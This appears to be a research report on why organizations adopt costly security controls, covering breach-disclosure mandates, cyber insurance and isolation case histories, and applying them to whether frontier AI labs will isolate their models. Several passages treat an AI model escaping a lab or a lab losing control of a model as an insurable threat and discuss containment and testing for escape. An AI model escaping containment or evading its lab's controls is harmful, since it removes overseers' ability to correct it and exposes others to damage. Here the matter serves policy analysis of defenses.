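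Some penalties follow violations more reliably than others. Since 2009, US health organizations have had to disclose breaches affecting 500 or more people. They had reported more than 650 by 2013, but the government had imposed fines in only a few cases, according to Vanderbilt University. One insurer, WellPoint, paid $1.7 million for a breach involving over 600,000 people, or less than $3 per person. Managers who weigh the cost of a control against such a fine could easily decide not to adopt it.

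PyPI's penalty is smaller but certain. Users without MFA cannot publish until they enrol, so PyPI doesn't need to investigate or go to court. A government can rarely shut down a hospital or a pipeline for failing to comply, because that would hurt the public the rule is meant to protect.

The mandates differ in too many ways to show how much each feature contributes. CISA's experience still suggests that a fine is not always necessary if an overseer with authority can see missed deadlines. New York's experience suggests that a fine does not make up for weak checking, since a firm that expects nobody to examine its certificate has less reason to fear a penalty.

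### Whether mandates themselves come only after a breach

If governments make a control compulsory only after a disaster, the decision is still reactive, but the regulator makes it instead of the firm. This is largely what happened with US pipelines. The Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security, relied on voluntary guidelines until a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the country's largest fuel pipeline on 7 May 2021. The agency issued its first compulsory directive within three weeks, mainly on reporting incidents, and in July it ordered operators to adopt specific protective measures.

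Other rules have less simple histories.

| Rule | Date | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| California's disclosure law | September 2002 | A bill already under discussion, then a breach at a state data center |
| US disclosure rule for health data | 2009 | A government plan to digitize patient records |
| New York's cybersecurity regulation | March 2017 | Breaches at various financial firms, with no single trigger |
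| US pipeline directives | May and July 2021 | The Colonial Pipeline attack |
| GitHub's MFA mandate | May 2022 | Takeovers of npm packages in 2021 |
| PyPI's first MFA mandate | July 2022 | Attacks on other platforms, but no known phishing attack on PyPI |
| CISA's new patching directive | June 2026 | Known attacks, and a forecast about AI |

California's legislators were already considering a disclosure bill when intruders broke into a state data center that held information about state officials, including the legislators. The center's managers took two months to tell them. The legislature then passed the bill quickly and with no votes against it, according to Murciano-Goroff. The breach sped up the passage of a bill that had been proposed in anticipation of breaches.

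GitHub's mandate was similarly reactive. It promised to improve account security on npm after attackers had taken over packages whose developers lacked MFA, and six months later it announced the requirement for its main site. PyPI acted earlier. It announced MFA for critical projects weeks before the first phishing campaign it knew of, and it had already scheduled the universal requirement before its first reported account takeover in late 2023. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2023) describes how the attacker removed the user from their own projects and deleted the account. PyPI did become stricter after a second takeover, when it stopped trusting the email addresses of all users who had not set up MFA.

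New York's regulation took effect six months before Equifax, a credit bureau, disclosed the theft of records on more than 140 million people, so that breach did not prompt it. The regulation did not cover credit bureaus until 2018, when the state extended it to them in response to the breach.

CISA's latest directive, *BOD 26-04* (2026), combines the two motives. It cites flaws that attackers already exploit, but also warns that attackers' use of AI may leave defenders less time to install a patch before attackers exploit the flaw. According to Inside Privacy, CISA's announcement also mentioned AI's effect on the number of flaws found. Within a week, FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, responded by requiring providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026, so the directive also affected private companies.

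Three of the seven rules examined here followed a specific harmful incident, as did the security rules of the banking network SWIFT. The other four did not, so mandates do not always follow a disaster. The seven were chosen because their histories are well documented, so they cannot be used to estimate how often regulators act first.

A mandate issued in response to a breach can lead many other organizations to adopt controls before they are breached themselves. Most of the pipeline operators that had to follow the 2021 directives had not suffered Colonial's breach, and most of the developers GitHub enrolled had never lost an account. CISA's catalogue is designed to work this way. A flaw is added only after attackers have used it, and every agency must then fix it, whether or not that agency has been attacked.

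Some regulators had also done much of the work before an incident gave them political support. California already had a bill, and the pipeline regulator had voluntary guidelines on which to base its directives. Without such a draft, officials must design the control while the danger continues, and firms then need time to build it.

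## What insurers have required, and what it changed

Insurers can press a firm to adopt a control without waiting for a law or a breach. An underwriter decides whether to insure the firm against cyberattacks and at what price, and can ask for better security first. Woods and Moore, in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, argue that insurers could use this influence to achieve public policy goals by private means. That depends on whether insurers know which controls prevent losses and will turn away firms that lack them.

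### How insurance can encourage or discourage a control

A firm applying for cover usually fills in a form about its security. An underwriter who dislikes the answers can refuse, charge more, or offer a policy on condition that the firm introduces MFA within 30 or 60 days. *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues, 2023), a study for the British security think tank RUSI, found insurers doing all of these.

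Insurers can also write a control into the policy. One clause from the insurer Chubb makes a customer bear more of the loss if an attacker uses a software flaw that the customer left unrepaired for too long. Some insurers scan their customers' systems from the internet. In 2021, one insurer found a critical flaw in the email servers of 750 customers and contacted them. An underwriter there said that only five or six still had the flaw a couple of weeks later.

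But insurance can also make a firm less careful, because the insurer will pay for much of the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose a control costs $300,000 a year and lowers the annual chance of a $10 million breach from 10 to 5 percent. An uninsured firm should buy it, since it reduces the expected loss by $500,000 a year. If an insurer pays everything above the first $1 million and charges the same premium either way, the control saves the firm only $50,000 a year, so the firm has no financial reason to buy it.

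The control would still save the insurer $450,000 a year in expected claims. The insurer could therefore offer the firm a discount, and any discount above $250,000 would again make the control worth buying. It could also refuse to insure firms without the control. Either way, the insurer has to know that the control works and that the firm uses it.

### What insurers asked before 2020

For a long time, many insurers did little to encourage security controls. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, collected more than 100 US policies to see how insurers priced the risk. According to Schneier's summary in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (2017), many used a flat rate, and only the more sophisticated ones took account of a firm's security controls. Under a flat rate, adopting an inconvenient control does not lower a firm's premium.

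*Mapping the coverage of security controls in cyber insurance proposal forms* (Woods, Agrafiotis and colleagues, 2017) compared the questions on 24 application forms from British and American insurers and brokers with two published lists of recommended controls. Most of the forms were no more than four years old.

| Subject | Forms that asked about it, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Protection from malware | 23 |
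| Legal and contractual compliance | 22 |
| Backups | 19 |
| Encryption | 18 |
| Regular tests that backups can restore data | 5 |
| A backup that the firm's computers cannot constantly reach | 0 |
| An air gap for high-risk applications | 0 |

The forms mostly covered controls that run in the background. None included a question about how a firm restricted administrator rights on its computers, although one of the two lists ranked this among the first things to do. A few included questions about whether firms divided their networks. Insurers may have asked harder questions later, in interviews or site visits, but Woods and colleagues expected growing demand from small businesses to make insurers rely more on the forms alone.

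### The tightening of 2020 to 2022

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) describes how insurers replaced their early hands-on security assessments with light questionnaires once they were competing hard for customers. MacColl and colleagues found that insurers who wanted to be strict lost business, because brokers could take a client to a competitor that asked for less. One underwriter recalled that a firm could answer no to every security question and still get a policy.

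Ransomware made cyber cover expensive for insurers to provide. The insurance broker Aon recorded more than four times as many ransomware claims among its clients at the end of 2021 as at the start of 2019. Many of the largest US insurers lost money on cyber cover in 2020 and 2021. They raised prices, reduced cover and began to insist on specific controls. By late 2021, nearly every organization except some very small businesses needed MFA and off-site backups to get ransomware cover. One underwriter declined any new customer whose remote-desktop connection, which lets staff control an office computer from elsewhere, was open to the internet. The customer could reapply after closing it.

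*Between a rock and a hard(ening) place* (Mott, Turner and colleagues, 2023) reports similar demands, based on interviews and a workshop with 96 professionals in insurance, security, government and related fields. Besides MFA, the controls insurers most often required included prompt updates, offline backups and network segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. The last two are forms of isolation. Offline backups cause relatively little inconvenience because staff rarely need them, but segmentation can get in the way of daily work. Insurers were therefore requiring at least one fairly burdensome control from firms that had not necessarily suffered a breach.

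Adopting MFA to obtain a policy was proactive for a customer that had not been breached, but the insurer required it in reaction to its own losses. Mott and colleagues found that insurers raised their standards mainly to protect their profits, and some interviewees thought insurers had priced the risk properly only after a shock. Breaches at some customers thus led to requirements for many others, much as the Colonial Pipeline attack led to rules for other pipelines.

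It is unclear how many firms adopted a control for this reason. An insurance executive told MacColl and colleagues that the demands had led to much broader use of MFA, but the researchers did not measure adoption before and after. The same seven researchers wrote both papers, apparently from the same interviews, so neither paper independently confirms the other. Many interviewees worked in insurance and had an interest in presenting it as good for security. The effect across the whole economy can only have been modest, since a British government survey found in 2023 that 30 percent of businesses had any cyber cover and 7 percent had a dedicated policy.

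Insurers also refused to cover some organizations regardless of their security controls. Brokers and underwriters named airlines, schools, hospitals and public bodies among the customers that struggled to get cover. One broker had found it almost impossible to get cover for new clients in such sectors, even if their security was excellent. A hospital that expects to be refused has no reason to adopt a control to get insurance.

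### Wrong answers and missing data

When insurers ask whether a firm "has" a control, they encourage firms to adopt it in name only. One company told its insurer that it had software to detect intruders on every computer, but consultants found in a test that nobody had ever switched the software from learning to blocking. Another insured firm made backups, as its insurer required, but the latest was 18 months old. A workshop participant complained that insurers did not care how a firm managed its backups, even if they were still connected and so not really offline.

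One specialist told Mott and colleagues that a reasonable security assessment would cost at least £15,000, and that most organizations paid little more than that for their policy. Scanning an applicant's network from the internet is cheaper but can mislead. One scan flagged a network that a company had deliberately left open for training, but missed everything else. Some insurers check applicants' answers only after an attack. In 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of a ransomware victim that had misrepresented its use of MFA. Such cases may make other applicants more honest, but they don't improve the victim's security.

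Insurers also know little about which controls work. Investigators cannot always find out how an attack succeeded, a thorough investigation may cost too much when the customer is small, and lawyers may keep the findings from the insurer in case of a lawsuit. One executive at a specialist insurer said its data did not clearly show that MFA made much difference. MFA may help more than the data show, because an insurer has no good comparison group if nearly every customer says it has MFA and some use it badly.

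### Whether insured firms take less care

*Ahead of the Breach* (Oyima-Antseleve, 2023) looked for moral hazard among US companies in the S&P 1500. The study counted a company as insured if its annual report said it had cyber cover or used security terms near the word "insurance". The odds of a breach were about 2.6 times as high for insured companies as for others of similar size and finances. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent range from almost no difference to more than six times the odds.

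Oyima-Antseleve suggests that companies buy insurance instead of improving their defences, but the spending data does not support this well. Company accounts rarely list security spending, so the study used overheads and research budgets as substitutes. Among companies with low overheads, it contrasts insured companies with uninsured ones, which spent slightly more if their cyber risk was higher. But the estimate for insured companies was nearly the same, and the difference was far from statistically significant. In the model that linked insurance to breaches, companies' security ratings did not predict breaches, so weaker defences may not explain the link.

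A more likely explanation is that companies expecting an attack are more inclined to buy insurance. In a survey of 5,600 professionals cited by Mott and colleagues, 89 percent of organizations recently hit by ransomware were insured, compared with 70 percent of the rest, but some victims may have bought their policy after the attack. Moral hazard remains plausible, especially where insurers require few security controls. One broker described insurance as a "crutch" for British councils and police authorities that had failed to invest in security. Neither study shows whether insurance makes the average insured firm safer or less safe.

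The RUSI interviews took place between September 2021 and February 2022, when insurers could largely dictate their terms. Softer prices since then may have weakened insurers' security demands, as competition did in the 2010s, but insurers still appear to make some. In the UK government's longitudinal survey, more businesses credited new insurer requirements with improving their security in 2025 than in 2024. The 11-page *Cyber Renewal Insurance Application* (2026) from At-Bay, a US insurer, still has a section on security controls. Neither source reports how often insurers refuse a customer because of a bad answer.

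### What cover AI labs can buy

The market for AI risks is much less mature. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) examines cover for AI agents, systems that plan and act with little or no human oversight. The report's contributors include staff of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most cover for agents is "silent", meaning that older cyber and liability policies may pay for an AI accident even though insurers did not include that risk in the price. A lab could therefore have some protection even if no insurer has asked how it contains its models.

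Insurers have started to exclude AI losses from these policies. Some also sell policies that explicitly cover AI, but on inconsistent terms. Trout and colleagues believe insurers could provide billions of dollars of explicit cover by 2030 if they work together. They think ordinary insurance will not be enough for the worst outcomes, such as a lab losing control of a model or a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

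A standard cyber policy may give an insurer little reason to care about stolen model weights. The policies that Woods and colleagues described in 2017 typically paid to restore lost data but excluded intellectual property. If a lab's policy works the same way, the insurer would pay little for a theft, because the lab would still have the original weights and the policy would not cover their lost commercial value. If an escaped model attacked another company, however, the victim could sue, and the lab could then claim on its liability policy unless that policy excludes AI.

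No insurer is publicly known to require a lab to isolate its frontier models. Labs keep their insurance policies private, so such a requirement may exist. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers ask about safeguards and require tests in which experts try to make the system misbehave, but their summary of recommendations does not mention isolation.

They also advise insurers to exclude, for now, the losses that businesses suffer when the company supplying their AI model fails. Three suppliers account for more than 80 percent of deployments, so a defect at one could cause a huge number of claims at once. The exclusion would protect insurers from ruin, but it would also give them less reason to press the labs for better security.

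### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

Suppose a lab wants $10 billion of cover against a catastrophe. If the chance of one is 1 in 100 a year, the insurer must charge at least $100 million a year to break even. If it is 1 in 1,000, $10 million is enough. Ten years without a catastrophe would hardly help the insurer choose between these prices, because such a run has a 90 percent chance of occurring in the first case and a 99 percent chance in the second.

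Even if the insurer knew that $100 million was the right figure, it would need a century of premiums to pay one claim. Car insurers avoid this problem by covering thousands of drivers who seldom crash on the same day, but there are only a few frontier labs. The risk also changes quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, which would mean an eightfold increase during a one-year policy.

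They reply that insurers need not wait for losses to accumulate. An insurer can test an AI system before covering it and use the scores in place of loss records. Some insurers already hire friendly hackers to test a company's network in this way. Testing should work better for common errors than for disasters. If a model escaped once in every 1,000 attempts, it would have a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 trials without an escape.

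An insurer can demand a control without pricing the risk accurately. Cyber insurers insisted on MFA in 2021 without good evidence of how much it reduced their losses. An insurer could send an inspector to check whether a lab's training systems can reach the internet, and refuse cover if they can.

### Compulsory and shared insurance

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that governments should consider making labs insure against catastrophes. One reason is that a company can lose no more than it owns. For example, a lab with $10 billion in assets might have a 1 percent annual chance of causing $100 billion of harm. Isolating its models would cost $200 million a year and halve that chance. The expected harm would fall by $500 million a year, but the lab's own expected loss would fall by only $50 million, so it would decline. If a law required $50 billion of cover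 and the premium matched the risk, isolation would reduce the premium by $250 million a year, so the lab would save money by isolating its models.

Trout proposes requiring labs to insure only against catastrophic risks. He favours a single specialized insurer for the few major labs, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Each lab would then have a stake in the others' precautions, since all of them would pay for a disaster at one. A single insurer could also be strict without losing customers to a more lenient competitor, which cyber insurers could not do in the 2010s. Trout would bar a lab from meeting the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, because the lab would in effect be insuring itself. He doubts that a mutual would form unless governments intervened.

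Trout and colleagues also suggest a mutual insurer for frontier developers, with government support for losses too large for private insurers. They point out that insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the 11 September 2001 attacks, which halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. But a government guarantee can create its own moral hazard. When Mott and colleagues asked about a guarantee for cyber insurance, an interviewee warned that "cheque books open" once the state promises to pay.

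Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund his article. He acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance. Schwarcz and Wolff, whose 2025 paper he cites, argue from the record of cybersecurity that liability and insurance can do only so much for AI safety. A mutual would remove the competition that weakened cyber insurance, but it would still need inspectors who understood the labs' systems and members willing to let them in.

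A mutual would also need to require isolation before it had paid any claims. Cyber insurers tightened their terms only after large ransomware losses, which they survived. A single AI catastrophe could use up a mutual's funds before the mutual had learned which controls to require.

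## Case histories of isolating critical systems

US nuclear plants, banks and biology laboratories have all accepted some form of isolation, even though it makes daily work harder. Google is a useful contrast because, after a serious break-in, it rebuilt its internal network on a principle almost opposite to isolation. Replacing the cryptography that protects the internet involves no isolation, but it is a large current example of organizations paying for a defence because of a forecast.

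### US nuclear plants

A nuclear plant's digital systems help keep the reactor safe, guard the site and let staff call for outside help in an emergency. The US federal rule 10 CFR 73.54, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, requires operators to protect all of these systems from cyberattack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010), repeats the rule's requirement for "high assurance" against attacks up to the "design-basis threat", the most capable attacker that a plant must withstand.

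Open Security Architecture's *10 CFR 73.54 Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks* describes the resulting design as five levels of security. In the regulator's model, the two innermost levels can send data outward but receive nothing from the levels further out. Plants typically enforce this with a data diode, hardware that carries signals in only one direction. An engineer in an office can therefore read a pump's temperature but cannot adjust the pump. Somebody has to scan software updates for protected equipment and carry them in on physical media.

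No cyberattack had harmed a US nuclear plant when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's cybersecurity rule took effect in 2009. The rule grew out of security orders that the Commission issued after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so it was mainly a response to anticipated sabotage. There had also been a near miss in January 2003, when a computer worm called Slammer reached the network of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection and disabled a safety display for almost five hours. The reactor was offline at the time.

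The Commission had unusual power over operators because nobody may run a US power reactor without its licence, but it still gave them a lot of time. The rule required operators to submit a plan by 23 November 2009, and each operator proposed its own schedule for carrying the plan out. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, wrote a model plan, *Cyber Security Plan for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2010). The Commission approved each operator's plan and sent inspectors to check the work. Plants had one-way devices and other early measures in place by the end of 2012, but most did not finish until around 2017, eight years after the rule.

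In June 2014, while plants were still carrying out their plans, the trade body petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to narrow the rule. According to the Commission's *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks*, the trade body wanted the requirements to focus on the devices most directly tied to core damage or sabotage of spent fuel. Operators evidently found it burdensome to protect devices less directly connected to safety. The Commission took seven years to refuse the petition (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2021).

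A newer rule comes closer to what the industry wanted. *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets operators of plants licensed under a separate, more recent set of regulations choose a programme scaled to the consequences of an attack. They must provide "reasonable assurance" instead of "high assurance". This may be sensible for a small reactor whose worst accident would do less harm, but it also means the strictest standard may not apply to many future plants.

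### Banks on the Swift network

Banks use Swift, a member-owned cooperative described in act digital's *Cybersecurity in the financial ecosystem*, to send each other payment orders. It connects more than 11,500 institutions, according to Finastra, a financial software company. In February 2016, thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank, sent fraudulent orders over Swift and stole $81 million. The bank's computers already had permission to use Swift's network, so the thieves did not need to break into it.

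Swift began a security programme that year, after this theft and other attacks on its users, according to the consultancy Deloitte. In April 2017 it introduced compulsory controls for every customer. The first control in Disruption Banking's list is to protect the "SWIFT environment" by separating the computers that handle Swift messages from the rest of the bank's systems. A bank may need dedicated machines for the staff who send payments, and has to keep ordinary office traffic away from them. The number of mandatory controls rose from 19 in the 2019 version to 22 in a later one.

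Most banks acted because another organization had been breached and Swift, which operates a network they could hardly do without, required them to. Swift says that by the end of 2017, about eight months after its rules appeared, customers accounting for over 99 percent of its messages had reported on their compliance. These were 89 percent of all its customers. However, Euromoney points out that the first deadline required banks only to report, not to comply in full, so some of them may have reported that they lacked a control.

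Swift backs its reporting requirement with several kinds of pressure. According to Swift's *Attest to increase community transparency*, customers must report again every year, and new customers must report before they can use the network. Swift may tell a bank's financial supervisor if the bank fails to confirm that it has all the mandatory controls. Banks can also ask to see each other's reports, which Finextra's *Swift publishes policy guidance for self-administered customer security controls* says can help them decide whom to deal with. A bank that ignores Swift might still worry about losing a larger bank's business.

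In 2021, Swift also began to require an independent assessment. Swift says that 89 percent of customers reported that year and that over 94 percent of those included an assessment, so about 84 percent of all customers had one. The assessor can be a bank's own audit department, which makes this check weaker than a government inspection.

The share of customers reporting stayed at around 90 percent for five years. If Swift has about 11,500 customers, more than a thousand institutions a year missed the deadline. They sent less than 1 percent of the messages, but a thief needs only a few messages from one poorly protected bank to order large transfers. Attacks on Swift users continued in 2019 and 2020 at a similar rate to previous years, according to Disruption Banking. The controls may still have worked, because they were meant to stop attacks from succeeding and could do little to stop criminals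 from trying.

### Google after the 2009 intrusion

In 2009, attackers broke into Google in a campaign later named Operation Aurora. Google disclosed in January 2010 that the attackers had stolen intellectual property and targeted at least 20 other organizations (Ellis, 2019, *9 Years After*). Like most companies, Google protected its internal network with a perimeter. Firewalls blocked outsiders, and remote employees connected through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link into the company. An intruder who got past the perimeter could reach much of what was inside.

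Google chose to stop giving anyone special access for being on the company network, rather than divide that network into sealed compartments. Under the new system, BeyondCorp, software checks both the user and the device before allowing access to a company application. *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security* (2014) describes removing the privileged internal network and moving company applications to the internet, and it explicitly rejects dividing the network as the main protection. BeyondCorp is therefore not isolation in the strict sense, although it also aims to limit how far an intruder can get from one compromised machine.

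Much of the burden of Google's move to BeyondCorp fell on the engineers who had to keep track of every device and adapt the company's applications. For other employees, the move removed an inconvenience, because they could work from anywhere without the VPN. Saltonstall (2017), in *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN*, calls it a "massive project" that began in 2010. In another article, Saltonstall and several co-workers describe how Google made the move without reducing productivity. Engineers first ran a simulation that recorded which connections the new rules would have blocked, so they could fix problems before cutting anyone off. Both accounts come from Google, which sells security products based on BeyondCorp and so has a reason to describe the move favourably.

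No regulator required the redesign. Google's management chose it after the company itself suffered a harmful breach, which makes this the clearest reactive case of the five. The breach may not have been the only cause. According to the 2014 paper, mobile devices and cloud services were also making perimeters harder to maintain, so Google might have made a similar change later without being attacked.

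Google's move to BeyondCorp took most of a decade. In 2014 Google was still removing its old network, and in 2017 its staff were still publishing advice on migration. By 2020, Google reported that most employees used BeyondCorp every day, which leaves room for exceptions. Because software enforced the rules at each request, Google did not have to rely on an annual declaration from each department, but outsiders had no comparable way to check that the rules were followed.

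### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

In 1973, biologists learned to combine DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Some feared that a bacterium carrying, for example, genes from a tumour virus might infect a laboratory worker or spread outside, though no such accident was known. According to Russo's retrospective in *The Scientist*, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for an international moratorium because the technology could be dangerous if researchers handled it improperly. Scientists voluntarily paused certain experiments from 1974 until February 1975, when they worked out how to resume at a conference in Asilomar, California.

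Nearly all the participants agreed that containment should be essential to the design of every experiment, and they matched its strictness to the estimated danger. Physical containment ranged from ordinary careful practice to sealed laboratories with airlocks and lowered air pressure, which keeps germs from drifting out. Biological containment used bacteria too delicate to survive in nature, so that a spilled culture would probably die, and DNA carriers that would not spread from one bacterium to another.

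Containment required researchers to accept delays, specialized rooms and bacteria that were awkward to grow, and they agreed to put off the most dangerous experiments. But for most of them the alternative was to continue the moratorium, and containment let them go back to work, which probably made the inconvenience much easier to accept.

At first the restrictions were voluntary. In June 1976, sixteen months after the conference, the US National Institutes of Health turned them into detailed guidelines that bound the researchers it funded. University committees checked proposed experiments, and a laboratory that broke the rules risked losing its grant. Private companies could choose whether to follow the guidelines.

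Even funded researchers did not always comply. In 1977, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, tried to copy the rat insulin gene using a DNA carrier that had not yet received final approval. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work.

The Institutes began to relax the guidelines in the late 1970s, as evidence accumulated that common experiments were safer than scientists had feared. The Asilomar participants had expected to revise the levels as knowledge and containment technology improved, so this was a planned review rather than a gradual build-up of exceptions. The later evidence makes the benefit of the original rules hard to judge. If the danger was small, containment may have prevented few accidents, but the scientists could not have known that in 1975.

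### The move to post-quantum cryptography

Much of the cryptography that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve. Nobody is known to have built one. NIST has approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, that are based on different mathematics. Organizations have a reason to switch early, because an attacker can record encrypted data now and decrypt it once such a computer exists.

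The change has two parts, and they are not equally inconvenient. One is to how computers agree on a secret key for encrypting a conversation, and the other is to the digital signatures and certificates they use to prove their identity. Cloudflare (2026), whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, turned on post-quantum encryption in 2022 for all the sites it serves, and its customers didn't have to do anything. By April 2026, this encryption covered over 65 percent of the human traffic reaching the company. By December the share was 73 percent, but those connections still used the older kind of certificate, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026).

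Replacing the means of proving identity takes more work. An organization has to find its long-lived keys, replace them, switch off the old methods, and then change the passwords those methods exposed. Its suppliers have to do the same. Cloudflare expects this to take years, and notes that public websites cannot simply drop the old cryptography because some visitors' browsers will not support the new kind. The 73 percent therefore measures adoption of the convenient part of the change, which mostly required no decision by the user.

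In June 2026, the White House warned in *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* that adversaries might already be collecting information to decrypt later. The order requires federal agencies to switch their most important systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030 for key agreement and the end of 2031 for signatures, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Each agency had 30 days to name someone to lead the work and compile an inventory of its cryptography, according to Digital Watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems*. Some government contractors must meet deadlines too, according to the law firm Wiley's *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026).

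The National Security Agency (NSA) sets separate rules for national security systems. New purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Otto also reports that the previous deadline for the government's overall transition was 2035.

| Organization | Earlier target | Target as of 5 December 2026 |
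|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies, most important systems | 2035 | End of 2030 for keys, end of 2031 for signatures |
| Cloudflare | 2029 | End of 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | "Several years out" | First half of 2027 |

Until late 2026, increasingly alarming forecasts about quantum computers led organizations to switch to quantum-resistant encryption. That spring, Google announced a much better quantum method for breaking a common form of encryption, and the company Oratomic estimated that a machine with only about 10,000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could do it. Google and Cloudflare both set 2029 as their target for the switch.

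In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. This evidence did not depend on a forecast about quantum computers. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They moved their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027, with critical systems to finish sooner. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

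Other organizations had already begun to respond. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their transition to post-quantum cryptography. The same day, Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft were among eight companies that endorsed the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The next day, Cloudflare brought forward its deadline. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said in a post quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) that the company had been briefed and that the matter was urgent.

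Organizations had known about the quantum threat for many years and set distant deadlines for addressing it. After a specific discovery, which resembles a near miss, several companies shortened their deadlines within a week. Firms using Apache web servers reacted in much the same way to a flaw announced in 2002.

The companies with the shortest deadlines also knew more than the public about what had gone wrong. But they may find the change easier than a government agency would, because they have less old equipment to replace. They have only announced dates, and nobody knows yet whether they will meet them. Even meeting the dates won't protect data that an attacker has already recorded if the old encryption eventually fails.

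### What made the burden acceptable

| Case | Trigger for most adopters | Main source of pressure | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Forecast, with an earlier near miss | Regulator that grants the licence | Government inspectors |
| Banks on Swift | Another organization's breach | Owner of the shared network | The bank, with an independent assessor since 2021 |
| Google | Its own breach | Company management | Google |
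| Recombinant DNA | Forecast | Researchers' consent, then their main funder | Local committees |
| Post-quantum cryptography | Forecast, then a discovered weakness | Government deadlines and large technology companies | Partly visible from outside |

In four of the five cases, most organizations acted before suffering a harmful breach or accident of their own. The nuclear regulator had the most power over its industry because it controlled licences, but it did not get the quickest results. Swift got answers from almost nine in ten customers in eight months because it required only a report, whereas the nuclear industry had to physically change its equipment, which took much longer. A high response rate by a short deadline may just mean that the requirement was easy to satisfy on paper.

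The number of organizations also mattered. The nuclear regulator oversaw only about a hundred reactors, so it could approve every plan. Swift served more than 11,000 institutions, too many for it to inspect itself. The biologists could agree on the outline of their rules at a single meeting because few people knew how to do the experiments, but their agreement would have become harder to maintain as companies took up the technique.

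People accepted a control more readily when it allowed them to do something they wanted. Biologists could resume their research, and Google's employees could work without a VPN. Nuclear operators had already been running their reactors before the rule, so they gained nothing comparable from protecting an additional device, and they tried to reduce the number of devices the rule covered.

These cases are not a representative sample, so the four out of five cannot show how often organizations isolate critical systems in time. Historians and security specialists remember Asilomar because scientists acted early. A profession that considered similar restrictions and rejected them would be much less famous, especially if no accident followed. In Operation Aurora, attackers targeted at least 20 organizations besides Google. A study of how firms respond to an intrusion would have to include all of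 them, not only Google, which rebuilt its network and published papers about it.

The US made security rules compulsory for pipelines only after the Colonial Pipeline attack, so a small industry that could harm the public does not necessarily get strict rules in advance.

### Which of these features frontier labs share

There are even fewer frontier labs than nuclear operators, so an inspector could examine each one closely, and the labs could agree on common restrictions without a large conference. The joint statement in December is evidence that two competitors can take on the same costly security task, in this case replacing cryptography, when both have seen the danger. But replacing cryptography delays the next model far less than isolating a training system might, so it is a fairly easy test of their willingness to cooperate.

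The other sources of pressure are weaker. US labs have not needed a licence to train a model, and they have no equivalent of Swift, whose network a bank must use to do business with other banks. Most labs rent computing from large cloud companies, which could make isolation a condition of service, but a cloud company that did so would risk losing some of its biggest customers. Some cloud companies also develop their own models or have invested in a lab, so they may share the labs' reluctance to slow down.

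Like the biologists of 1975, specialists at AI labs understand the danger better than most outsiders. A lab that has paused training after an incident also resembles them because it needs better containment to resume work. However, the biologists answered to a public funder that could enforce the agreement, while labs answer to investors, who are more likely to lose money from a delay than to demand one.

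The cases also vary in how closely they match the technical problem of isolating a model. A nuclear plant's one-way devices let data out and block incoming commands, whereas an AI lab protecting its weights has to limit what goes out. Recombinant DNA research is a closer comparison for containing a model, since in both cases the danger starts inside. Biologists could add a second barrier by using bacteria that die outside the laboratory, but AI labs have no equally dependable way to stop a copied model from working on someone else's computer.

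In a forum post, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish recommended secure rooms for AI work and looked to nuclear energy and other high-stakes fields for methods that labs could borrow. One of their reasons was a leak in January 2024, when a model from the French company Mistral reached the public, apparently through an employee of a firm with which Mistral had shared it. Secure rooms would let outside auditors examine a model's weights without taking a copy away. The three researchers left open whether such a room would reduce productivity by 20 percent or by a factor of ten.

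A plant's control systems do much the same job for decades, so an operator can adapt to a one-way connection once. AI researchers change their code every day and regularly need new data and tools, so a one-way connection at a lab would repeatedly obstruct their work.

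## AI labs' security commitments and practice up to June 2026

No licensing authority or shared network imposes isolation on AI labs, so they have mostly written their own rules. Many have published safety frameworks, which are company policies stating which dangerous abilities a lab tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks include security promises. Some labs have also described the controls they had in place, so their promises can be compared with the controls they reported.

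### How a capability threshold is meant to trigger a control

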